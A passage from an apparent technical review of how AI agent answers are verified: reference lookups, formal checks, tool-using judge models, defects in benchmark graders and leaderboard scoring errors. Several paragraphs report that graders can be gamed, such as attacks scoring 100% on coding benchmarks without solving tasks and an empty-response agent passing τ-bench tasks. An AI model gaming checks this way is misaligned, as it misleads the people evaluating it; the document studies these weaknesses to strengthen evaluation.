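The syntax check settled 40.9% of the checkable claims, the identity check 48.7% and the tables 10.4%. The verifier never needed the simulation.

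A formula must match the reference exactly, while a number may differ from it by up to a set tolerance. For formation energy, the tolerance is 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25%. When a claim fails, the verifier gives the model the reference value and prompts it to answer again, which Polat and colleagues call *gated correction*.

Without the verifier, the models made no mistakes on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recently catalogued ones. Overall, 22% of the formulas they committed to were wrong, and gated correction reduced this to 4%. The correction step gave the models a reference value for about 32% of the formula answers, 3.2 times fewer than if every prompt had included one. This reduction counts only the values given to the models, since the identity check also has to consult a database.

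Including the reference facts in every prompt left only 0.3% of the committed formulas wrong. But the models often replied in loose prose, and the verifier could not read a formula in 42% of cases. If such answers count as failures, the failure rate was 43% when the facts were always supplied and 25% with gated correction. These rates reflect the verifier's ability to read answers as much as the models' performance, because 65% of the unreadable answers contained the right formula.

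A supplementary test further weakens the case for gated correction. Polat and colleagues looked up every compound live in PubChem and added the result to the prompt. Of the answers, 4.8% then lacked a readable formula and 0.2% of the rest were wrong, for a total failure rate of about 5%. This took one model call per prompt, while gated correction averaged 1.75 across the whole study. Looking up every compound therefore seems the better choice for the formulas of named compounds.

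Live lookup did much worse for crystals, finding only about a fifth of them and sometimes returning the wrong form of a substance. Titanium dioxide, for example, can crystallise in several forms. When the prompt asked about rutile, a search by formula returned the most stable form in the database instead.

### Why detection limits the gain

The effect of gated correction depends on five rates. Take the claims for which a model committed to a value both with and without the verifier:

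- $e_0$ is the share of these claims that are wrong before correction, and $e_1$ is the share that are wrong afterwards.
- $r_d$ is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags (detection).
- $r_p$ is the share of those flagged wrong claims that the model then gets right (repair).
- $\phi$ is the share of right claims that the verifier flags by mistake.
- $\rho$ is the share of those mistaken flags after which the model changes its right answer to a wrong one.

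A wrong claim becomes right only if the verifier flags it and the model repairs it, which happens with probability $r_d r_p$. The wrong claims that remain make up $e_0(1 - r_d r_p)$ of the total. A right claim becomes wrong only if the verifier flags it by mistake and the model then spoils it, which adds $(1 - e_0)\phi\rho$. Nothing else can change a claim, so

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\phi\rho.$$

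For formulas, the measured rates were $e_0 = 0.22$, $r_d = 0.82$ and $r_p = 0.97$. If the last term is small enough to ignore,

$$e_1 \approx 0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) \approx 0.045.$$

The predicted error rate of 4.5% is close to the observed 4%. Perfect repair would lower the predicted rate only to 0.22 × (1 − 0.82) ≈ 4.0%, while perfect detection would lower it to 0.22 × (1 − 0.97) ≈ 0.7%. The last term, which covers right answers that correction made wrong, was small because the models rarely abandoned a right answer, even though about half of the verifier's flags on formulas were false alarms. Correction fixed 86 formula answers and spoiled six.

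Repair worked 80% to 97% of the time for every kind of claim, since a model usually uses a value it is given. Detection rates varied far more. The verifier detected only 19% of the wrong formation energies, and the error rate for formation energies fell only from 31% to 24%. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the verifier detected none of these errors and the model's error rate did not improve.

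Flagging more claims doesn't help if the model isn't given a reference value. Polat and colleagues added a second detector, which flags a claim when the model gives different values in repeated attempts. The share of wrong formation energies detected rose to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values. With no reference value to copy, the models got only 46% of the flagged answers right on the next try.

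The gain also depends on how often a model is wrong to begin with:

| Model | Wrong formulas before correction | Wrong formulas after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. Polat and colleagues say the same of Claude Sonnet 5, but its 10% error rate left some room. By the identity, the fall from 10% to 8% means the loop caught and repaired only about a fifth of Claude Sonnet 5's errors. Neither frontier model's change was statistically significant.

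Correction can only lower the accuracy of a model that makes no mistakes. Both frontier models answered every question about physical constants correctly until false flags led them to change a few of those answers. These losses disappeared after the researchers updated an outdated reference value. On the half-lives of isotopes, where both models made mistakes, correction raised accuracy from 88% to 99% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 93% for GPT-5.5. The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks, because the study ran many statistical tests and neither gain remained significant under the strictest adjustment for multiple testing.

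### When the verifier misreads a right answer

The verifier could read aspirin's formula when it was written as "C9H8O4", but not as "C₉H₈O₄", which uses special subscript characters. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers tested separately, writes formulas with these characters. Half of its formulas were wrong, and the verifier caught almost none of the errors.

A parsing error can also make correction look more effective than it is. In the test on physical constants, accuracy first appeared to rise from 84% to 99% after correction. An audit found that the verifier had dropped the exponent from values such as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ and marked them wrong. When it prompted the models again, they wrote the same values in a form it could parse, and it counted these as corrections. With a better parser, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after.

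Band gaps caused a different problem because the models and the verifier did not use the same convention. A *band gap* is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The models had reported experimental values, but the verifier's reference values, from the Materials Project, came from a type of calculation that gives results 1 to 2 electronvolts lower. Of the 116 band gaps that the verifier flagged, 107 were correct by experiment. When the researchers accepted either convention, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. Changing the flagged answers to match the database would have replaced measured values with less accurate calculated ones. Stating the convention in the task avoids this problem, but a verifier for ordinary prose has to infer the convention from the answer or accept any documented one.

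A report should also give the share of answers that the verifier could read, because the accuracy figure leaves out the rest. In the baseline runs, the verifier found a space group in only 54% of the answers to those questions, and 94% of these were right. Accuracy over all the answers could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 97%, depending on how many of the unreadable ones were right.

### Correcting a fact without correcting the answer

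A verifier can correct a fact that doesn't affect the final answer. Polat and colleagues gave the models 52 tasks that build on a checkable fact, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. The models gave the right final answer 83% of the time without correction and 80% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 205 flags that the researchers audited, 203 were on claims that didn't affect the answer. The verifier also didn't check the arithmetic after the formula, where many of the remaining mistakes occurred.

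The researchers then had the verifier calculate the final quantity itself and give the result to the model if the model's answer differed. Accuracy rose to 90%, mostly because Qwen3-235B improved from 73% to 100%. In the London example, the verifier would now check the conversion to Fahrenheit as well as the 18 °C reading.

Asking the models to find their own mistakes did not help. When they criticised and revised their answers without tools, the error rate for formulas changed by at most one percentage point, and for formation energies it rose from 31% to 38%. Reviewing an answer can't help a model recall a formula it never learned. In a longer procedure, a model writes questions about its own claims and answers them separately. This took four model calls and brought little improvement.

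### Turning an explanation of code into formal statements

Some claims can't be looked up in a database, such as an agent's explanation of why a program crashes or its argument that two pieces of code do the same thing. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had a model translate such explanations into facts that a logic program can check.

One of their tests used 20 bugs in which a program reads a variable before giving it a value. The translated explanation has to establish three facts:

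$$\text{uninitialized}(x) \wedge \text{flow}(x, y) \wedge \text{use}(y).$$

In words, $x$ has no value at some point in the code, its contents pass to $y$, and the program then uses $y$. If any of these three conditions is missing, the checker returns "don't know".

The agent explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. After one translation, the checker could confirm only 18 of the 88 valid ones, because the model often left out facts from the explanation. Combining five translations raised this to 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the bugs. The checker confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, but with so few cases, its true false-acceptance rate could be as high as about 22%.

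In the other test, the agent judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong about eight of 20 pairs, and the checker caught six of these errors. In one case, the agent had assumed from the names of the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` that they always give opposite answers. The checker treated them as unrelated.

The same caution led it to reject three correct claims of equivalence. In one, a programmer had only rewritten a `switch` statement as a series of `if` statements. A rule that called every pair different would have caught the same six errors but rejected all six of the agent's correct claims of equivalence. Sistla and colleagues also chose 15 of the 20 pairs because their set of logical statements could fully describe those pairs.

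A larger gap is that Sistla and colleagues checked only whether an explanation's conclusion follows from its claims about the code. A sound explanation also needs those claims to be true, but the researchers left comparing them with the real code to future work. The same kind of check on a weather answer would confirm that 18 °C equals 64.4 °F without checking that London's high was 18 °C.

### Judge models with tools

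Fixed patterns and logical rules take work to write for each subject. A more flexible approach is to give a judge model tools and let it decide what to look up. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to judges that choose the better of two answers. The system can search the web for each factual claim or run code, and it falls back on an ordinary judge if no tool seems useful.

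| Task | Judge without tools | Judge with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On the factual answers, prompting the judge in detail and having it write its own answer before judging gave most of the improvement that web search did. On the programming problems, the judge without tools did worse than chance. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4 and the right ones from an existing dataset, and the judges may have preferred the style of a model similar to themselves. Running the code largely removed this bias.

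Tools didn't always help. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the best judge without tools beat them. On easy programming problems, where judges without tools scored above 97%, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's failures. In nine, the system picked the wrong tool, for instance checking facts when the better answer was the one that refused to help with something dangerous. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools. These judges used GPT-4o and older models, so the exact figures are out of date.

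A judge with a calculator can also help when the reference answer is written differently from the answer being checked. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to compare an answer with a reference, using Python and a unit converter when necessary. The model can confirm that 291.15 kelvin equals 64.4 °F, but it can't detect that the reference is wrong, for example because it gives the temperature in Manchester when the question was about another city.

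CoSineVerifier learned to use tools in two stages. It first imitated successful tool calls, and then reinforcement learning added a bonus for correct verdicts reached with a tool and a penalty for wrong verdicts reached without one. The second stage raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0% on the cases where it used tools. On VerifyBench-Hard, a different benchmark from Li and colleagues' VerifyBench, it scored 91.9%, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's much larger o3. Tools may not explain the whole lead, since a larger model the same team trained without tools scored 90.0%.

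Other judges inspect the results of an agent's actions. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 runs of 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. For tasks that changed files, databases or documents, the harness replays the agent's actions so the judge can open the resulting files or query the database. For research tasks, the judge searches the web. In one example, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the release date of a report's latest version. A judge without tools couldn't confirm the date, while a judge with a browser opened the report's page and found that it was 19 September.

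The benchmark scores judges by F1, the harmonic mean of their precision and recall in recognising successful runs. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 (out of 100) and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can sometimes make up for not having them. More reasoning did not make up for it in GPT-5 mini, which did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its high one.

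For the file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues used scripts that test the final state to determine most of the correct verdicts. A judge with tools is therefore most useful for requests that have no such script.

### Long research reports

Research agents write reports with dozens of claims and sources, so people are tempted to have a judge model read whole reports. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges notice errors. The researchers took real reports and traces and had a model insert one error into each, such as a claim the evidence doesn't support. Two annotators confirmed the errors. A judge succeeded if it scored the original above the damaged version.

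The best of 14 judges succeeded in 45.7% of cases with reasoning errors, 54.5% with tool-use errors and 47.5% with errors in the final report. A judge also failed if it gave both versions the same score, so these results are not quite comparable to guessing. Several small models scored close to zero, which suggests that they seldom detected any difference.

GPT-5.4 detected 91% of the structural errors in tool use, but only 37% of the errors where the evidence didn't support the agent's work. Its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it scored a report passage by passage instead of all at once. However, a judge that scores passages separately may miss problems that only appear in the whole report, such as a gradual drift away from the question.

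Human experts find this work hard too. In *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026), PhD-level specialists working unaided correctly labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of checkable claims from research reports. The project then let a model challenge labels by submitting evidence, and an expert decided whether to change each challenged label. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. This process can correct only labels that are challenged, so it misses errors that the experts and the model share.

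### Claims that no lookup settles

When no reference answer exists, a critic can still try to prove an answer wrong. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models challenge each other's answers to mathematics questions. A critic has to give a specific objection, such as a counterexample or a faulty step in the algebra. Other models judge only that objection, and if they disagree, people decide. Checking one step is much easier than checking a long proof. If the objection is correct, the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still contain an error that no critic found.

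Marro and colleagues note that subjective questions lack this kind of evidence. A program can check the forecast behind advice on what to wear or a claim of "ideal weather for a walk", but not the judgement. The same is true when a report calls a result "surprising" or a policy "too expensive".

Lookups also can't establish whether an answer is relevant. If a user asks about London and the agent replies with five correct facts about Manchester, every claim passes. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the extractor can't copy a warning that the agent left out. To find them, someone has to start from the question and list what a good answer must contain.

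## Testing the checks and the tools

Both a check and the tool that supplies its evidence can be wrong. If the check for the London question looks for the characters "°F", it will always reject "64.4 degrees Fahrenheit", and the agent's low score won't show that the check is at fault. A check's author should run it on answers and traces whose correct verdicts are already known before anyone relies on its scores.

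### An acceptance test for a check

Suppose the London task requires a reading from the weather tool and allows a difference of one degree. These test runs cover the main ways in which its check could go wrong:

| Test run | Correct verdict | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution: a call for London, then "64.4 °F" | Pass | The check is broken or the reference is wrong |
| A call for London, then "about 64 degrees Fahrenheit" | Pass | The check insists on one wording |
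| Calls for Manchester and London, then "64.4 °F" | Pass | The check forbids harmless extra steps |
| A call for London, then "66 °F" | Fail | The tolerance is too wide |
| A call for Manchester, then "61 °F" | Fail | The check accepts any temperature |
| No call and an empty answer | Fail | The check rewards inaction |
| No call, then "64.4 °F" | Fail | The check ignores the trace |
| Deliberate attempts to pass without doing the task | Fail | The check has a loophole |

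The author should then repeat every run several times from a reset state. If a verdict changes, the check may depend on leftover files, a time limit or chance.

The last step is to alter one rule in the check and see whether any verdict changes, which programmers call *mutation testing*. Let $V$ be the check, $V'$ the altered copy and $C$ the set of test runs. The tests detect the alteration if

$$V(c) \neq V'(c) \quad \text{for at least one } c \in C.$$

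If the author deletes the rule that the call must name London, no verdict in the table changes. The run that calls the tool only for Manchester still fails, because 61 is more than one degree from 64.4. To test the rule, the author needs to add a run in which the agent calls the tool for Manchester on a day when the high there is also 18 °C and answers "64.4 °F". The full check fails this run, but the check without the rule passes it.

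*VerifierBench* put the checks of existing agent benchmarks through a similar procedure. It also required the test runs to expose three useless checks: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. It dropped 45 of its initial 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Five other tasks had answer keys that contradicted the rules about default arguments, and one check gave different verdicts on the same run.

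Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official checks of six benchmarks and found that most of the defects made a check too lenient. Four of the benchmarks had many:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 checks accept at least one near miss, and in 24 more tasks an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE, a coding benchmark | 106 | 36 checks give full marks to the reference patch with a section missing |
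| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 checks accept a wrong solution or reject a right one |
| MCP-Atlas, which uses a judge model | 500 | The judge changes its verdict on identical input in 72 tasks and rejects a correct paraphrase in 47 |

On the 33 τ²-bench tasks, the checks caught an average of only 53% of the near misses, such as a run with one required step missing.

Deliberate attacks can be very effective. Zhang and colleagues cite one that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes another attacker that got a patch known to be wrong past the tests in 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Even a check that passes all these tests may fail on an answer unlike any its author tried.

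### When a model writes the check

Writing checks by hand is slow, so an obvious shortcut is to have a model write them. *VerifierBench* tested 19 models on 222 tasks involving tool calls, changes of state and code. Each model received the instructions and environment that an agent would get, but no reference solution. It wrote a check, which the researchers then ran on hidden test cases, 4,993 in all. The score combines the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), both in percent:

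$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 100.$$

A perfect check scores 100. A check that rejects everything has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 100, so it scores 0. A check that accepts everything also scores 0.

True positive rates ran from 21.1% to 70.2% and true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. Every model's checks were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. These five models illustrate the range:

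| Model | TPR | TNR | Score | Attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 | 6.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

A check that rejects everything looks strict because it catches every mistake and attack. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro would rank above GPT-6 Astra on true negative rate alone, although Doubao's checks rejected nearly three quarters of the valid solutions. In the records of nine models, checks that rejected every case for their task produced 88% to 96% of false rejections. Such checks reject even the reference solution, so anyone who has that solution can detect them by running each check on it once.

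The models had no reference solution, so they had to write their own tests. But a model bases these tests on the same understanding of the task as its check. In a task about a bank's credit cards, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that allowed only listed tools, and the list omitted a harmless query that the task permitted. The model's test run didn't use that query either, so it couldn't reveal the omission. The finished check rejected all nine valid solutions.

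The researchers traced 119 false rejections to unjustified rules in 16 checks. For eight of the checks, the model's tests had worked as intended but used only solutions that the faulty rule allowed. For the other eight, the model submitted the check even though no correct run had passed in its tests.

A useful test is a correct answer that changes something the task leaves open, such as writing "Fahrenheit" in full when the check looks for "°F". More tests like the existing ones would not help, and neither would wrong answers, since the check already correctly fails "I don't know". The check's author can find useful tests by asking which sentence of the task requires each rule. *VerifierBench* suggests this remedy but did not test it.

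In a separate experiment, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high hardly helped, changing its score by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in another. The choice of harness mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex.

### What Veritas changes

Veritas is a harness for writing checks. It gives the model three things that an ordinary coding harness lacks:

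- a list of the evidence that the check will receive, with an instruction to trust the final state over the conversation
- a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, for requirements that a task leaves unstated
- nine principles, such as judging outcomes instead of methods and making each comparison as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong

One banking task required the agent to record that it had verified the customer's identity. To create a near miss, Zhang and colleagues removed the call that wrote this record. A check from an ordinary harness still passed the run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The check from Veritas queried the database, found no record and failed the run.

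All harnesses in the main comparison used the same model, GLM-5.2. The scores below are Cohen's κ between the generated checks and the official ones, and a missing verdict counts as wrong.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Veritas's lead on τ²-bench is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once. When they repeated the run for Claude Code, the best ordinary harness on that benchmark, its κ changed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead of 0.061. They also developed Veritas partly on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so the other two rows are better evidence. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two.

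The principles seem to matter most. Without them, Veritas's κ on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, below the 0.563 of the ordinary harness it is built on. The model used the extra rules and evidence to write more requirements, and the resulting checks wrongly rejected more solutions. False rejections remain the main weakness even with the principles, since Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

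### How a check's errors distort a score

A check's errors can push a score above or below the agent's true accuracy, $\theta$. With FPR = 1 − TNR for the false positive rate and all rates as fractions, the earlier formula for the expected share of passes is

$$\text{observed} = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

Take an agent that is right half the time and a check with a TPR of 0.70, about the best in *VerifierBench*, and an FPR of 0.05. The observed rate is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.375. The agent loses 15 points to false rejections and gains 2.5 from false acceptances. Solving for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

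$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.375 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0.50.$$

The denominator, which is the *VerifierBench* score divided by 100, is known in statistics as Youden's index, $J$. The correction fails when $J$ is zero, and a small $J$ magnifies any error in the measured rates. Even in this example, measuring the TPR as 0.60 instead of 0.70 would put the agent's estimated accuracy at 0.325 / 0.55 ≈ 59%.

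Measuring the rates well takes many trustworthy grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* considers a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 that passes 30% of answers. It calculates that a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 human-graded answers, however many answers the judge grades. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had only 48 such calibration answers for each of the two conditions it compared. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but its interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7.

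The formula also fails when a judge finds no problems, because it then returns zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that caught roughly a fifth of known problem types reported a problem rate of 0% in one batch of conversations. Measuring how many problems the judge missed requires independent grades.

A correction is most dangerous when it applies one agent's error rates to another. Suppose a second agent is right 60% of the time but words its answers unusually, so the check passes only half of its right answers, along with 5% of its wrong ones. Its observed rate is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.32. Correcting this with the first agent's rates gives (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.65 ≈ 42%. The second agent is better, but the correction widens its apparent deficit to the first from 5.5 points to 8.5.

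Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same reversal with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two judge models were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a $J$ of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points:

| Method | First judge | Second judge |
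|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The confidence intervals for the shared correction excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion would have looked reliable. With separate error rates, the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from human grades for a sample of each model's own answers and adjusts their average using the judge's grades. It got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead about threefold. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with its uncertainty, and making a weaker claim if the $J$ values are low or far apart.

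Such differences can change a ranking. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), experts graded runs by web agents and ranked Claude first. The benchmarks' own programs rejected 42.3% of the runs the experts judged successful and understated the overall success rate by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, accepted 18.0% of the runs the experts judged failures, overstated the success rate by 7.9 points and ranked GPT-4o first.

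A check's error rates can also change as the models it grades improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without a reference answer whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded grew stronger. Calibration on an older agent may therefore be useless for a newer one.

### The 2025 audit of agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35%. The agent that returned empty responses passed tasks such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, where doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state.

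The audit found that benchmarks can greatly overstate or understate performance. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the data but not the data's shape. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, understated a leading agent's success rate on web-browser tasks by 28 percentage points because websites had changed since the checks were written. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

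Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

| Part | Question | Examples of what to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | Can an agent solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability under test? | Nothing remains from earlier runs; the agent can't reach the answers; an automatic solver can complete the task |
| Outcome validity | Does the grader pass a run exactly when the agent has completed the task? | Text matching handles synonyms and negation; state checks cover what should stay the same; evidence supports the judge model's accuracy |
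| Reporting | Can readers see how far to trust the results? | The data and grading code are public; the report gives statistical uncertainty, baselines and the effect of known flaws |

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development, removed an overstatement of 33 points. But a checklist mostly examines a benchmark's design, and a sound grader can still produce a wrong score if the surrounding software doesn't run it.

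### Scoring errors on public leaderboards

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compared two harnesses on τ-bench's airline tasks. Tool-Calling was written for that benchmark, while Generalist is meant for any task. Nine models ran in both. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, which suggests that a general-purpose agent gives up a lot of performance for its flexibility.

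Liu (2026) showed in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the gap came from the grading. τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and Generalist often stopped without formally ending it. So the grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's, and HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the two agents tied overall.

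Some of the recovered points are undeserved. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, a weakness that Zhu and colleagues had found. Tool-Calling already benefited from this weakness, so the new comparison is fairer, though both scores may be too high. On tasks that required a change to the database, Generalist's score still rose from 0.28 to 0.33. All 23 previously ungraded runs that passed those tasks contained the required change.

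Liu found three other errors that produced believable numbers and no warning in the scores:

- HAL counted some model calls twice when it added up costs. This exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs but left 46 unaffected, so it distorted comparisons between agents.
- In 68% of 2,334 public airline records, HAL listed the grader's actions as the agent's. The grader replays the reference solution to find the correct end state, and the environment had logged these steps in the same list.
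- τ²-bench's command for re-grading old runs misread four files. It rebuilt their environments without the tools that the simulated customers had used, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

The mixed-up records matter for any check that relies on traces. In 58 records, the agent had called no tool, but the record showed the complete reference solution. If the London trace had this fault, a check could find a call for London that only the grader had made.

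Correcting a grader can change how models rank. After τ²-bench publicly corrected the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A leaderboard that mixes scores from before and after such a change compares results from two different tests.

Each of these errors would have been easier to notice with one extra piece of information. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs the grader graded, labelling each recorded action with whoever performed it, and naming the grader's version next to every score. A re-grade should list the verdicts it changed and stop if too many replayed tool calls return new results. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their leaderboard and added notices within five weeks, but had not changed the published numbers by early November 2026.

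### One corrupted tool result

A correct check can't rescue an answer if the agent received false data. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, measured the damage with 31 mathematics problems. A hidden program replaced the result of at most one tool call per run with a plausible wrong value. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. With working tools and no verification step, both models solved every graded problem. The table shows their accuracy in runs with a corrupted result:

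| What the agent did about errors | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No verification step | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Required review of its own work before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The optional checks helped little because the agents seldom used them. The agents asked the fresh copy for a review in 7 of 54 runs and used the different calculation in 19 of 55. When they did use one of these checks, the final answer was right in 25 of 26 runs. That rate could overstate how well the checks work, because the agents may have used them mainly when an error was easy to spot.

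The test's design also made it easier for required review to get a perfect score. Only one call was corrupted, so an agent that repeated the call received the true value, as happened in 11 of 55 runs. A tool with a lasting fault would have returned the same wrong value again. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. One agent received only the root 8 for the equation $x^2 - 11x + 24 = 0$, noticed that such equations usually have two roots, and found the other, 3, by factoring. But the weather agent could not work out by reasoning alone that London's high is 18 °C if its tool reports 15.

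### Tool outputs that leave something out

A tool can work correctly and still mislead the agent through the text it returns. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied this in a research assistant for a historical archive. The assistant's search tool never fetched more than 20 documents, so its output began with "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched.

Jeffries wrote two versions of the tool's output for each of 40 searches. Both reported the same result, but only the clear version gave the missing details, sometimes with an instruction on how to treat them. Three models answered a question from each version five times, which made 1,200 runs. The table covers the 32 searches that Jeffries had not used to refine the grading instructions:

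| What the original wording left out | False or unsupported claims, original wording | With clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the text was not searched | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

Clear wording almost solved the first two problems but barely affected the last. The models kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers, even when a label identified them as document numbers. Jeffries concludes that the software has to enforce the distinction itself, for example by rejecting a document number where it needs a scan number.

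A judge model that reads the same output misses the same omissions. Jeffries wrote false answers for the first three kinds of omission and showed them to three judges. The judges accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the original wording and rejected them all 90 times with the clear wording.

Jeffries then took 46 false answers that agents had actually given and varied both the judges' question and their evidence. The figures are the shares of verdicts that accepted a false answer:

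| Question to the judge | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The judges could recognise these errors, but only when they had the facts and a question that made the facts relevant. The rates don't show how common such omissions are, since Jeffries chose cases where the wording was known to mislead. The agents also couldn't search again, though they could in normal use.

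To find omissions like these, a developer has to compare the output the agent sees with what the tool's code did. Jeffries had coding agents do this for the archive's software, and they found 12 further discrepancies. A weather tool needs the same check, because "High in London: 18 °C" is misleading if the tool took the figure from yesterday's forecast.

### What a second tool can catch

A second tool helps only if it is unlikely to share the first one's faults. Suppose each of two weather services returns a wrong high temperature for 2% of requests. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of requests. But if both copy a faulty reading from the same weather station for 1% of requests, they agree on a wrong value for that 1%, and both are wrong at least 25 times as often as with independent errors.

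| Fault in the London run | Does a second weather service reveal it? |
|---|---|
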